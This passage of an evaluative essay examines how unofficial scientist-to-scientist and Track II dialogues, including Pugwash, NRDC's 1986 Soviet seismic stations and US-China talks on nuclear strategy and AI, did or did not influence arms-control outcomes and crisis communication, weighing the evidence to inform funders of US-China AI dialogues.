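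Martin believes the meetings made a difference. American articles discussed what was good for America, but in conversation a visitor could explain why limiting missile defences was also in the Soviet interest, and could raise the point again at the next meeting if the listener was unconvinced. After several years of contact, the Soviet scientists also had reason to think the Americans were sincere. In Evangelista's account, which Founders Pledge quotes, Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the balance of forces between the two countries.

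### Did the scientists persuade their leaders?

The Soviet members of Pugwash were eminent, and they or their superiors in the Academy could speak to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, and members of the small commission that handled arms control. Evangelista argues that they had this access when decisions were being made, and that Soviet leaders came to understand the argument against missile defence in the years when the scientists were making it.

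There is very little direct evidence that any scientist made the argument to a leader. The Soviet government kept its deliberations secret, and *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the conferences' privacy among the difficulties facing historians. Evangelista did get into archives in Moscow, and he considered one document particularly valuable, a report on the first 15 years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972. But Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, and with the treaty only four months old, he had good reason to make the conferences sound influential.

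Soviet officials at least paid attention. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a military official in the same delegation argued against it, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. Officials also attended when the study group met in Moscow that December. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Doty, Ruina and Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's former science adviser, on the American side. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record identifies Aleksandr Shchukin as an active Soviet participant. He was one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet missile defence system, so the Americans were now arguing with someone whose opinion mattered.

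Timerbaev had also met Shchukin, in less friendly circumstances. His memoirs are a rare account of how the idea moved through the Soviet bureaucracy. He says American officials began proposing mutual limits in early 1964. The first approach seems to have come on 16 January, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, spoke to the Soviet ambassador. That was 11 days before the Udaipur conference opened.

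Other approaches followed, to a deputy foreign minister and to well-known Soviet scholars who took part in Pugwash. Timerbaev's superior, Kirill Novikov, told him to collect them all in a file. Novikov already thought it virtually impossible to build a defence that worked, and believed that trying would only provoke the other side into building more missiles.

In late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev raised the matter with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who signed a note asking the party leadership to order a study but crossed out the three-month deadline. Shchukin then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966 the Soviet ambassador nevertheless received instructions to find out whether the Americans would agree to limit missile defences and offensive weapons together.

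This account strengthens the claim of transfer, because it shows that word of approaches to Pugwash scientists reached the Foreign Ministry and contributed to a proposal to the leadership. Martin found no evidence that the two governments used Pugwash to learn about each other's intentions, and the file is a small piece of such evidence. But Timerbaev describes the scientists as receiving an American message, not arguing for a change of policy, and the same message had already arrived through the ambassador. As the diplomat who drafted the key note, he might give his own ministry the leading part, but he had no obvious reason to invent the earlier official approach.

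Another six years passed before the treaty. In public, Soviet leaders continued to oppose limits on defences, including when Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. In the summer of 1968 the governments agreed to negotiate, but Soviet-led troops then entered Czechoslovakia, and official talks opened only in late 1969. The unofficial meetings continued during the delay. In February 1969, Feld proposed in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR* (1969) that the next Pugwash conference discuss how many missiles each side needed for deterrence. The conference took place that October, and the study group met in Moscow the day after it closed.

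### The leaders may have wanted a treaty anyway

By the time of the official talks, Soviet leaders may have decided that missile defence did not work. Existing projects had failed, and some internal assessments were pessimistic. If so, they would have given up little by signing a treaty. The treaty allowed each country two sites, one of them around its capital, so the Soviets could keep the system they had begun to build around Moscow.

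Soviet leaders also had positive reasons to sign. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) emphasises the influence of American experts but lists several other Soviet motives. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, and they foresaw the arrival of missiles with several warheads. They hoped for formal equality with the United States, better relations with the West, and savings to spend on the civilian economy.

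Evangelista argues that none of these motives was decisive and that some people in Moscow remained optimistic about missile defence. In that case, the scientists were probably crucial, because they gave leaders a reason to give up something the leaders thought might work. If every technical adviser had already lost faith in the technology, the leaders would have signed whether or not they accepted the Americans' reasoning. Martin thinks the two accounts are about equally likely.

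Soviet negotiators used the language of strategic stability, but they may have adopted it because they knew the Americans would like it. American officials could have explained the argument themselves, as McNamara did at Glassboro, but they would have been less persuasive. A Soviet leader had more reason to suspect a trick when the American defence secretary advised him not to defend Moscow than when the vice-president of his own academy did.

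Kubbig's claim that the Americans in the two groups brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" is therefore stronger than the evidence allows. Martin is more careful, but she too calls the case a "big win" for Track II, which is too strong for something she thinks is about as likely as not. When readers questioned her, she narrowed her claim. She said the treaty might have happened without Pugwash, but that if the scientists had any effect, it was to make the Soviet side keen on extensive limits and willing to propose them.

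Martin tested six common claims about Track II against the case. The table gives her ratings and the main reasons for them.

| Claim about Track II | Martin's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It produces new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans brought the argument with them |
| It changes participants' views | Strong | Millionshchikov changed his position within months |
| Those views would not have changed otherwise | Weak | The argument was in print, but the scientists had few other chances to discuss it |
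| Participants pass ideas to governments and affect policy | Weak | They had access to leaders, but there is little record of what they told them |
| It shares information and builds relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | Scientists came to trust each other, but officials probably did not |
| It leads to solutions that suit both sides | Weak | The treaty improved relations but had a small direct effect on the arms race |

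The 1972 missile defence treaty and an accompanying agreement on offensive missiles were the first arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union alone, and they made later ones easier to negotiate. But the number of Soviet warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. Martin doubts that the limits on missile defence did much by themselves to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

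She also chose the case because it looked like a great success. She reasoned that a few big wins may account for most of the good that dialogues do, so it makes sense to study the biggest. This is a fair way to find out how much a dialogue can achieve, but not how often dialogues achieve that much.

### Why the contacts were useful

The 1972 treaty was a diplomatic opportunity rather than a response to an emergency. The case therefore supports maintaining unofficial dialogues so that they can be used when a good opportunity arises, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would work as a backchannel in a crisis.

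If Pugwash scientists helped bring about the treaty, it was because Soviet leaders were already inclined to agree. The scientists gave them a respectable reason for a policy that was becoming attractive on other grounds. Martin found no sign that the scientists talked leaders into something they did not want. She thinks the scientists are less likely to have caused the broader Soviet shift during the 1960s from planning a first strike towards deterrence, much of which came from the military. On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how Richard Nixon's administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time in negotiating the treaty.

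American scientists were also helped because some US officials were telling Moscow the same thing. An American AI scientist who urged Beijing to accept a limit that Washington rejected would be in a much weaker position than Gell-Mann was.

The other condition was access to decision-makers, which depended on the centralised Soviet system. A handful of men made the decision, and the Academy's leaders knew them. *The paradox of state strength*, a study of Soviet and Russian security policy, found that after the system began to open up in 1989, campaigners with foreign contacts were freer to promote their ideas but less effective. Decisions in China are also concentrated at the top, so a well-placed Chinese scientist might achieve what Millionshchikov may have.

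## What do other nuclear channels show about long waits, lapses and failures?

Rani Martin chose to study the missile defence treaty because it looked like a success. Other channels from the nuclear age give funders less reason to expect benefits years later. There is little evidence that the meetings caused the good outcomes that came years afterwards, and the best-documented success took six weeks.

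The table compares six cases. The last was an official channel, but it shows how long two governments can keep meeting without a visible result.

| Channel | Began | What followed | Delay | Money | Strength of the causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and the nuclear test ban | 1957 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Six years from the first conference, 11 months from the "black box" proposal | Mostly private donors; the US group spent about $20,500 in 1964 | Weak: governments bargained over the proposal, then dropped it |
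| Henry Kissinger's Pugwash contacts | Early 1960s | US opening to China, 1971–72 | More than four years from a conversation in Prague | Part of Pugwash | Very weak |
| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and Soviet Academy of Sciences | May 1986 | American instruments near the Soviet test site, July 1986 | Six weeks | Private donors; about $2.4 million for the first year | Strong for the instruments, weak for any treaty |
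| The same contacts and Russian uranium | 1986 | Conversion of 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel | Several years | Not separate from the above | Asserted, but not traced |
| US-China nuclear dialogue run by Pacific Forum | Before 2019 | Informal talks resumed in 2024 after a five-year gap | No official nuclear dialogue by 2022 | Includes a $200,000 grant | No clear result to explain |
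| US-China ambassadors' talks (official) | 1955 | Nothing important by 1971, in Kissinger's view | 16 years | The two governments | No clear result to explain |

### The "black boxes" of 1962

From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. The hardest problem was policing underground tests. Seismometers could detect an explosion, but scientists could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets suspected that the inspectors would spy. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that by the end of 1962 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three.

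That September, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested a way round the problem. Each country would accept sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", on its territory, and an international authority would collect and analyse the recordings. With enough of this data, the authority would need very few inspections. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1962) reported that US negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones.

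The proposal reached the top of both governments within four months. In November the Soviet delegation put it forward at the disarmament conference in Geneva. A few weeks later it offered three sites and said foreigners could help install the equipment. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev discussed the boxes in their letters, and in January 1963 officials from the two countries exchanged measurements of background noise at possible sites. The Americans thought they might manage with seven stations in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets would accept only three, and the talks ended on 31 January.

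This is a well-documented case of transfer, but it is much weaker evidence that Pugwash produced the treaty. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it did not need black boxes. It contained no verification system. Its text was almost identical to a draft the Western powers had presented on 27 August 1962, a week before the London conference opened. Agreement became possible when Khrushchev stopped insisting on a halt to underground tests as well. Richards and Zavales attribute the new flexibility on both sides to the fright of the Cuban missile crisis.

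Christian Ruhl, in his Founders Pledge report, accepts that nobody used the boxes but thinks they helped to move a deadlocked negotiation. His view has support from Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and did not belong to Pugwash. Seaborg saw the idea as a breakthrough because it showed the Soviets loosening their position. But the boxes revived discussions of a complete test ban, and those discussions failed. Governments then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

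The episode also caused some confusion about who had proposed the boxes. Khrushchev believed that they were a British proposal to which the United States had agreed, while Kennedy had heard that they were a Soviet proposal. Kennedy explained in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, that the American signers had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. The deniability that governments like in unofficial talks also makes it easier for the other side to mistake an idea for an offer. Official diplomacy was no clearer on this occasion. Khrushchev thought an American ambassador had offered to accept two to four inspections a year, but Kennedy wrote in the same letter that the ambassador said he had mentioned only eight to ten.

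The lack of seismologists mattered. Kennedy pointed out that the three Soviet sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, so stations there would detect more tremors but would help less in identifying them as earthquakes. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament that the scheme would need a very large number of boxes and that someone might tamper with them, according to The Press' *A-Test Ban* (1962). The six scientists had gained the attention of three leaders for an idea that still needed much technical work.

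### Kissinger in Prague

Other evidence supports Ruhl's doubts that Kissinger's conversation in Prague with Antonín Šnejdárek changed American policy.

Kissinger certainly spent time in these circles. Radio Prague's *Shared destinies* places him at a Pugwash conference in the Czech town of Karlovy Vary in September 1964. The conversation about China took place in January 1967, and a memorandum of it survives. *Understanding Kissinger* (Fang, 2018), an article on Niall Ferguson's biography, includes the memorandum in its account of how Kissinger began to think about China.

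But Americans at Pugwash could have noticed the trouble between Moscow and Beijing years earlier. Donald Brennan, an arms control specialist at the Hudson Institute, attended two conferences in England in the summer of 1962 and described his private conversations there in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963). At one session a Soviet general asked how the West would feel if Chinese troops were stationed on territory under Soviet control. Brennan replied that the West could contemplate it at least as calmly as the Soviets could, and every Russian at the table grinned. Šnejdárek gave more specific information, saying that Moscow feared an understanding between Washington and Beijing. By 1969, however, Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and any national security adviser might have spotted the opportunity.

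When Richard Nixon wanted to approach Beijing, messages went through a secret channel run by Pakistan's government, and he kept even the State Department out of it, according to The New York Review of Books. He did not use anyone from Pugwash. Kissinger may have got an idea from Pugwash, but he had to find the contacts he needed elsewhere. A participant in an AI dialogue who enters government may likewise find that the new job requires contacts they didn't make there.

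### Instruments at the Soviet test site

The 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences is the hardest case to reconcile with the premise that readiness takes years to build.

On 22 May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, NRDC proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations beside each country's main nuclear test site. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had his government's approval for the basic idea by 28 May, and NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement that day. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence for its equipment in just over a week. The first station opened on 9 July. This account comes from *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) by Thomas Cochran, the NRDC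 physicist who thought of the project. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee formally backed the project in *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the day the station opened.

Private citizens had put American instruments around a Soviet nuclear test site after their governments had argued about such instruments for more than 20 years. They could do it quickly because the Soviet government had already changed its position. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in 1985 and announced that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. His government also saw some publicity value in the project, and the party resolution ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

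Older contacts may have helped too. Velikhov had attended Pugwash conferences before he advised Gorbachev, and Gorbachev later told Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's co-founder and an organiser of the conferences, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, repeats this as part of a fairly strong case for Pugwash's influence. Gorbachev may have been being polite to Rotblat, but if he meant it, NRDC benefited from work that Pugwash had begun almost 30 years earlier. Either way, NRDC needed a proposal, money and a Soviet scientist who could get permission, but not a long-running dialogue of its own.

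The stations were useful for a reason that takes a little arithmetic to see. In 1974 the two countries had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the strength of the seismic waves, but waves leaving the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakened less on the way than waves leaving Nevada. Richards and Zavales give a formula for each site, in which *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons:

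- In Nevada, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*.
- In Kazakhstan, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*.

An explosion in Kazakhstan at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. For that magnitude, the Nevada formula would give a size of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference, but Cochran argued that their correction had been too small and had led Washington to accuse the Soviets of cheating. Instruments in Kazakhstan that recorded American tests could help determine the right correction, because the US government knew the size of its own explosions. The early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

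Both governments soon limited what the scientists could do. The Soviet government had allowed the instruments in, but it could still switch them off whenever it wanted. After it resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test and sealed the instruments. Delays in getting the team back to restart them kept the stations out of action about half the time. Still, the Americans received advance notice of Soviet tests, which was unprecedented, and Cochran insisted that the main purpose was to show that nobody could test in secret.

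The Reagan administration was more obstructive. It told the Soviet seismologists that they could not visit the proposed American sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. The Soviet government refused, so the seismologists spent seven days in the United States and, while in California, helped choose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. Congress was more receptive. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) attributes the vote partly to the project. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn.

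The Senate approved the 150-kiloton treaty in September 1990, 16 years after Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed it. The NRDC project's stations solved a technical problem, but van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that verification had never been the main obstacle. Several American administrations wanted to go on testing, and doubts about Soviet honesty gave them an acceptable reason to continue. Christopher Paine worked for NRDC, so he had some interest in blaming politics for the project's limited results. Still, political will was the larger problem. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor a complete ban as well as Washington had demanded in 1963, yet no ban followed.

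Admirers of the project also credit it with a later and much bigger result. The introduction to Columbia University's *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* describes Cochran's early cooperation with the Soviets as an important basis for the agreement that turned 500 tonnes of Russian highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 Hiroshima-type bombs, into reactor fuel. Cochran kept working on the subject, and in January 1992 he and Paine advised a Senate committee on how to stop nuclear weapons spreading as the Soviet Union broke up (Cochran and Paine 1992). But many governments, laboratories and companies had reasons to want the uranium made safe after 1991. Praise in the introduction to his own oral history does not establish how much Cochran's earlier work contributed.

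### Lapses and long silences

Pacific Forum, an American research institute, runs an unofficial US-China dialogue on nuclear strategy that resumed after a five-year break. In June 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese participants at the first talks since 2019 had given assurances that their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge had advised on a $200,000 grant for the dialogue. Restarting it therefore took a modest amount of money, but it also required Beijing's permission, which funders could not secure.

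Despite the gap, the participants discussed one of the most dangerous subjects between the two countries, which fits the research on dormant business contacts. It is less clear that the assurance was worth much. Ruhl warns against taking it at face value, and an American official who had never met the speaker would have had little basis for judging it.

The dialogue also achieved little by its own standard. David Santoro of Pacific Forum, whom Ruhl quotes, thinks that unofficial nuclear talks should work towards official ones. In 2022 he wrote that there was still no official strategic nuclear dialogue. The Chinese had at first relied on prepared talking points, and for a long time the two sides mostly explained their positions instead of looking for ways to bring them closer. Santoro still thought that the United States had benefited greatly, because China publishes so little about its nuclear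 forces. This may be true, but his organisation ran the dialogue, and outsiders can hardly check the claim.

The official talks between American and Chinese ambassadors were an even longer disappointment. Their diplomats met 134 times between 1955 and 1971, according to The Wire China, and Kissinger called the meetings "sterile". He had reason to belittle them, since he and Nixon took the credit for the breakthrough that followed by another route. But a funder who had paid for 16 years of such meetings would have found it very hard to decide when to stop, because the next American president might still have wanted to go to Beijing, however many rounds had failed.

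Money can run out before an opportunity arrives. The American Pugwash group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year (about $410,000 in 2019 dollars), but in most years it got by on about half that. In 1964 it took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. The following October it expected to fall $9,000 short, and it recovered only when the Ford Foundation began to give substantial help. Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it striking that such an influential group had struggled to raise so little. He also doubted that equally impressive scientists would have the same trouble today.

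Funders' interest has nevertheless risen and fallen with the apparent danger. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes a golden age of foundation support for peace and security research in the 1970s and 1980s, a decline after the Cold War and a revival after the September 2001 attacks. This pattern is poor insurance, because donors who leave when the danger seems to have passed and return after a disaster will have the fewest contacts ready when a crisis comes.

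### Who remembers the failures?

People remember the dialogues that seemed to work. Ruhl lists unofficial talks that grew into official ones, including the workshops that the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman held for Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s. Some participants later became negotiators, and many observers credit the workshops with preparing the way for the Oslo Accords of the 1990s. Ruhl also lists unofficial US-Iranian talks before the 2015 nuclear deal, though he does not trace how they led to it. He acknowledges that self-promotion makes some of these claims hard to evaluate.

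Nobody has counted all the unofficial channels of the nuclear age, so their success rate is unknown. Two famous successes could have come from five dialogues or from 200, and a funder would have much less reason to pay for another dialogue in the second case. Organisers seldom write the history of a dialogue that fizzled out, and its funders have little reason to commission one. The Wilson Center finds that evidence of foundations' success in spreading their ideas is often fragmentary and that full evaluations of their work are still scarce.

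Long-lived channels also tend to look more successful in the record, because a breakthrough is likely to happen while they are running, whatever its cause. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a diplomatic breakthrough for reasons unrelated to a dialogue. Over 15 years, the chance of at least one is 79%, and the participants will naturally remember having discussed the subject. A breakthrough during the life of a channel is therefore almost no evidence that the channel caused it. The same arithmetic is part of the case for dialogues as insurance, since a channel that keeps going will probably still be there when an opportunity arises.

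The participants have written much of the history themselves. Rotblat was Pugwash's secretary-general and one of its main historians. In about December 1962, three months after the black box proposal, he wrote to the *New York Times* to dispute Kissinger's comments on it and to defend Bertrand Russell's version, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635* (2014). Cochran gave his account of the 1986 project in a speech accepting an award for it. For *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), on the origins of the American programme to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, Benjamin Soskis relied partly on foundations' own reports, and he lists participants' testimonials among his most helpful sources.

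Some of the evidence for Pugwash's influence is circular. The historians Kraft and Sachse treat its candidacy for the Nobel Peace Prize in the 1960s as a strong sign that it had achieved something. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, praised Pugwash's role in the test ban in his letter supporting the nomination. Wiesner knew the negotiations well and may have been right, but the nomination rested partly on letters like his, so it can't independently confirm the claims in them.

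In October 1963, the month the test ban took effect, Pugwash's newsletter included an item headed "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" in a section on how others saw the conferences (Pugwash, 1963). Many now regard the ban as one of Pugwash's greatest successes. If outsiders could ask this so soon after it, a quiet year is weak evidence that a dialogue has failed.

The record probably omits some successes, because unofficial talks are private and governments prefer to take credit for their own decisions. A possible example dates from 1962, when a Soviet general told Brennan about a friend who commanded a division and might use his nuclear weapons without permission if he was about to lose a battle. Brennan suggested fitting the weapons with combination locks that only a distant headquarters could open. Most of the Soviet participants he described this to were unimpressed. But the physicist Lev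 Artsimovich saw the point at once, objected that the headquarters would become an attractive target, and put Brennan's sketch in his pocket. Brennan was sure Artsimovich would take the idea home.

That sketch may have done more good than several of the celebrated cases if it helped persuade anyone in Moscow to install locks, but the conversation achieved nothing if nobody looked at it again. Brennan's notes don't show which happened, and he asked his readers not to reproduce or quote them. Unrecorded successes of this kind may partly offset the forgotten failures, but we can't know by how much.

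### Böhmelt's estimate

A statistical comparison could avoid some of these problems by including failures. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt attempted one in a 2010 study of third-party mediation in conflicts. He found that official mediation generally worked better than unofficial mediation, and better still when unofficial tracks supported it. According to Founders Pledge, the combined approach was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone.

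Even the size of the effect is uncertain. The sentence Ruhl quotes from Böhmelt describes an advantage of about 20 percentage points, which differs from a factor of 1.2. If official mediation succeeded in 40% of cases, a factor of 1.2 would raise that to 48%, while an extra 20 percentage points would raise it to 60%.

Ruhl considers the result weak evidence in any case, because nobody assigned the extra tracks at random. Organisers may choose disputes where they expect to succeed, and parties to milder disputes may be more willing to accept help. Governments that badly want a settlement may invite more people to work on it. Any of these patterns would give the combined approach a better record even if the unofficial talks contributed nothing.

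The comparison is also imperfect because the two sides in the AI dialogues usually meet without a mediator. More importantly, officials were already involved in Böhmelt's combined cases. A dialogue kept as insurance has to be useful after official talks have broken down or before they have begun, and an average taken from active mediations is weak evidence of whether it would be.

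## Do unofficial channels stay open and help during an emergency?

The experts who kept meeting in 2025 had to deal with a government that had lost interest, but in an emergency governments would care strongly about who talks to whom. The dispute that makes unofficial contact valuable also gives both sides reasons to stop it. An expert who calls a colleague in the rival country can look disloyal, and her government can cancel her trip, order her to keep quiet or prosecute her.

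This closure risk matters because an unofficial channel is a useful backup only if it is sometimes open when the official one is shut. Suppose each channel has a 50% chance of being shut in a crisis. If they fail independently, at least one will be open in 75% of crises. If a single order from the leadership shuts both, that figure falls to 50%, the same as with the official channel alone.

### Official lines that went dead

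Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, China's foreign ministry announced eight reprisals in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks, including those on avoiding accidents at sea, and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) listed these five as cooperation on the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

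Beijing cut talks on drug trafficking and the climate to punish Washington over Taiwan, although neither subject had anything to do with Taiwan. A government that uses talks this way has a reason to cut the ones the other side values. If American officials came to value a channel on AI safety, Beijing would have more reason to cut it.

The military silence lasted well over a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024), America's most senior general did not speak to his Chinese counterpart until about a month after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, and the talks on safety at sea and in the air did not resume until April 2024. The newspaper describes the generals' call as the first senior military contact since Pelosi's visit, but the two defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe, had spoken in November 2022,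 so Beijing could evidently make an exception when it wanted to.

In February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's office asked for a call, and China refused. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the Americans had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Requiring a proper atmosphere first would rule out using a crisis line during a crisis.

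China still communicated through its embassy, whose senior diplomat protested to State Department and White House officials three days after the shootdown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Zack Cooper, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the magazine that the Chinese answer the phone when they think it would help them. If he is right, the line failed because Beijing saw no advantage in answering, and a private American caller might have failed too.

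Kimmel, the former diplomat, notes that China also pulled back from dialogues after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese jet collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a study of hotlines, finds little empirical evidence about whether they work, and warns that existing ones might not survive a nuclear war or a cyberattack. It suggests that donors would learn more by finding out why China does not answer hotline calls than by funding another hotline.

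### What unofficial contacts did in the same months

Unofficial meetings continued while the generals were not talking to each other. Some time after Pelosi's visit, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York non-profit, held a discussion between Americans, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese. NCAFP's summary, *Resisting a "New Normal" in the Taiwan Strait*, calls for private and direct communication at all levels because the existing channels were not working. The participants probably talked by video, since Lee and Thornton (2023), in *De-Escalating Tension and Restoring Reassurances across the Taiwan Strait*, describe a later meeting as the committee's first in-person meeting of this kind in three years.

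In these talks, one side could explain a grievance to the other. At a separate US-China meeting summarised in NCAFP (2023), a Chinese participant reminded the Americans that Xi had telephoned Biden before Pelosi's trip but failed to prevent it, and that this drew much public criticism in China. An American official who heard this might have understood why Chinese leaders saw so little use in telephone calls. The two sides also found that they remembered the Biden-Xi meeting in Bali in November 2022 differently. The Americans thought their president had offered assurances and a commitment to work on principles, but had made no agreements.

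The AI dialogues carried on as well. Yale and Renmin University in Beijing held two rounds on AI in April 2023, two months after the balloon, according to Renmin University of China (2023). The Brookings-Tsinghua teams met in Milan on 29 September that year. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the topics included drone swarms, and Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology helped close the meeting. His university belongs to the Chinese military, so a military academic was discussing weapons with Americans at a time when China's generals would not.

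The dialogue may have slowed down, though. The teams held their first six rounds between October 2019 and April 2022, or one every six months. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022) describes the sixth, which they held by video. The next two rounds took almost 18 months. China's pandemic restrictions could account for this as easily as politics could.

Some Chinese participants were also cautious about being publicly identified. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) mentions, at the end of its list of team members, a few important ones who prefer not to be named. People with that concern when relations are calm would probably be more nervous about calling an American during a crisis.

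So the official and unofficial channels did not fail together, which supports the insurance argument. But these were scheduled meetings, most of them months after the event. There is no public sign that anyone used a private contact in the first week of February 2023 to ask what the balloon was doing or whether China would retaliate. A writer for China-US Focus also found the unofficial exchanges of the pandemic years disappointing, partly because neither government had clearly endorsed them. Michael Swaine, who has long studied crises between the two countries, also wanted better channels. In a paper on Taiwan three months after Pelosi's visit, he recommended a regular private channel alongside reliable official ones (Swaine, 2022).

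The clearest official use of an unofficial channel came at the end of the freeze. In early November 2023, half a dozen senior retired American officers, including a former head of the National Security Agency, quietly met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Wire China (2024) reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese before Biden met Xi the following week. Military contacts resumed the next month. But the presidents' meeting was already scheduled, and the officers were helping to reopen contact rather than handle an emergency.

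### The warning of 2020

Supporters of the backchannel can cite one recent case in which it seems to have worked. A former American policymaker who was at the Defense Department in 2020 told Ruhl in an interview that Chinese officials so feared an American attack that they sent signals through some Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. The signals reached the Pentagon, and its leaders telephoned their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.

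There is good evidence for both the fear and the calls. Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) traces how the fear grew in public. In August 2020 a retired Chinese naval officer wrote that Donald Trump might start a small, controllable conflict in the South China Sea to help win re-election. In September the US Air Force practised seizing an island using Reaper drones, and some airmen wore patches showing a drone over a red silhouette of China. A magazine printed photographs of the patches, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, treated them as evidence of a war plan.

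The Americans responded through official channels. The two militaries held a video meeting on crisis communication on 28 and 29 October, according to Reuters. On 30 October General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that the United States was not going to attack. According to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*, the Pentagon later confirmed in its annual report on China that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had ordered such a call.

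The part played by the dialogues is much less certain. The evidence for it comes from one person, whom Ruhl does not name, and there is no public record of which dialogues carried the signals, who spoke, or when. Press accounts based on Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* attribute Milley's call to intelligence reports and do not mention Track II. A former White House official told The Washington Times (2021) that senior officials there knew of no such intelligence.

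These accounts may all be true. The same newspaper found that the scare was confined to the Pentagon and began in mid-2020, as we would expect if the information came in at a lower level and went up through one department. Intelligence analysts could also have used what Americans heard at the dialogues, so a general reading their report might not have known where the information came from. Ruhl's source is therefore plausible, though a second witness would make the case much stronger.

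Even if the source is right, the Pentagon might have learned of the fear anyway from the *Global Times*. But that paper is often inflammatory, and an American analyst could easily dismiss its editorials as propaganda. A worried Chinese expert speaking privately would be better evidence that officials in Beijing were actually afraid. This is a modest contribution, but it could matter a great deal if it persuaded someone to pick up the phone.

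The warning also seems to have travelled slowly. Ruhl dates the episode to the summer, but the calls we know most about took place at the end of October. If those were the calls his source meant, the message took weeks or months to have its full effect. It helped only because the Chinese feared that an attack would come just before an election whose date everyone knew, and most emergencies would allow far less time.

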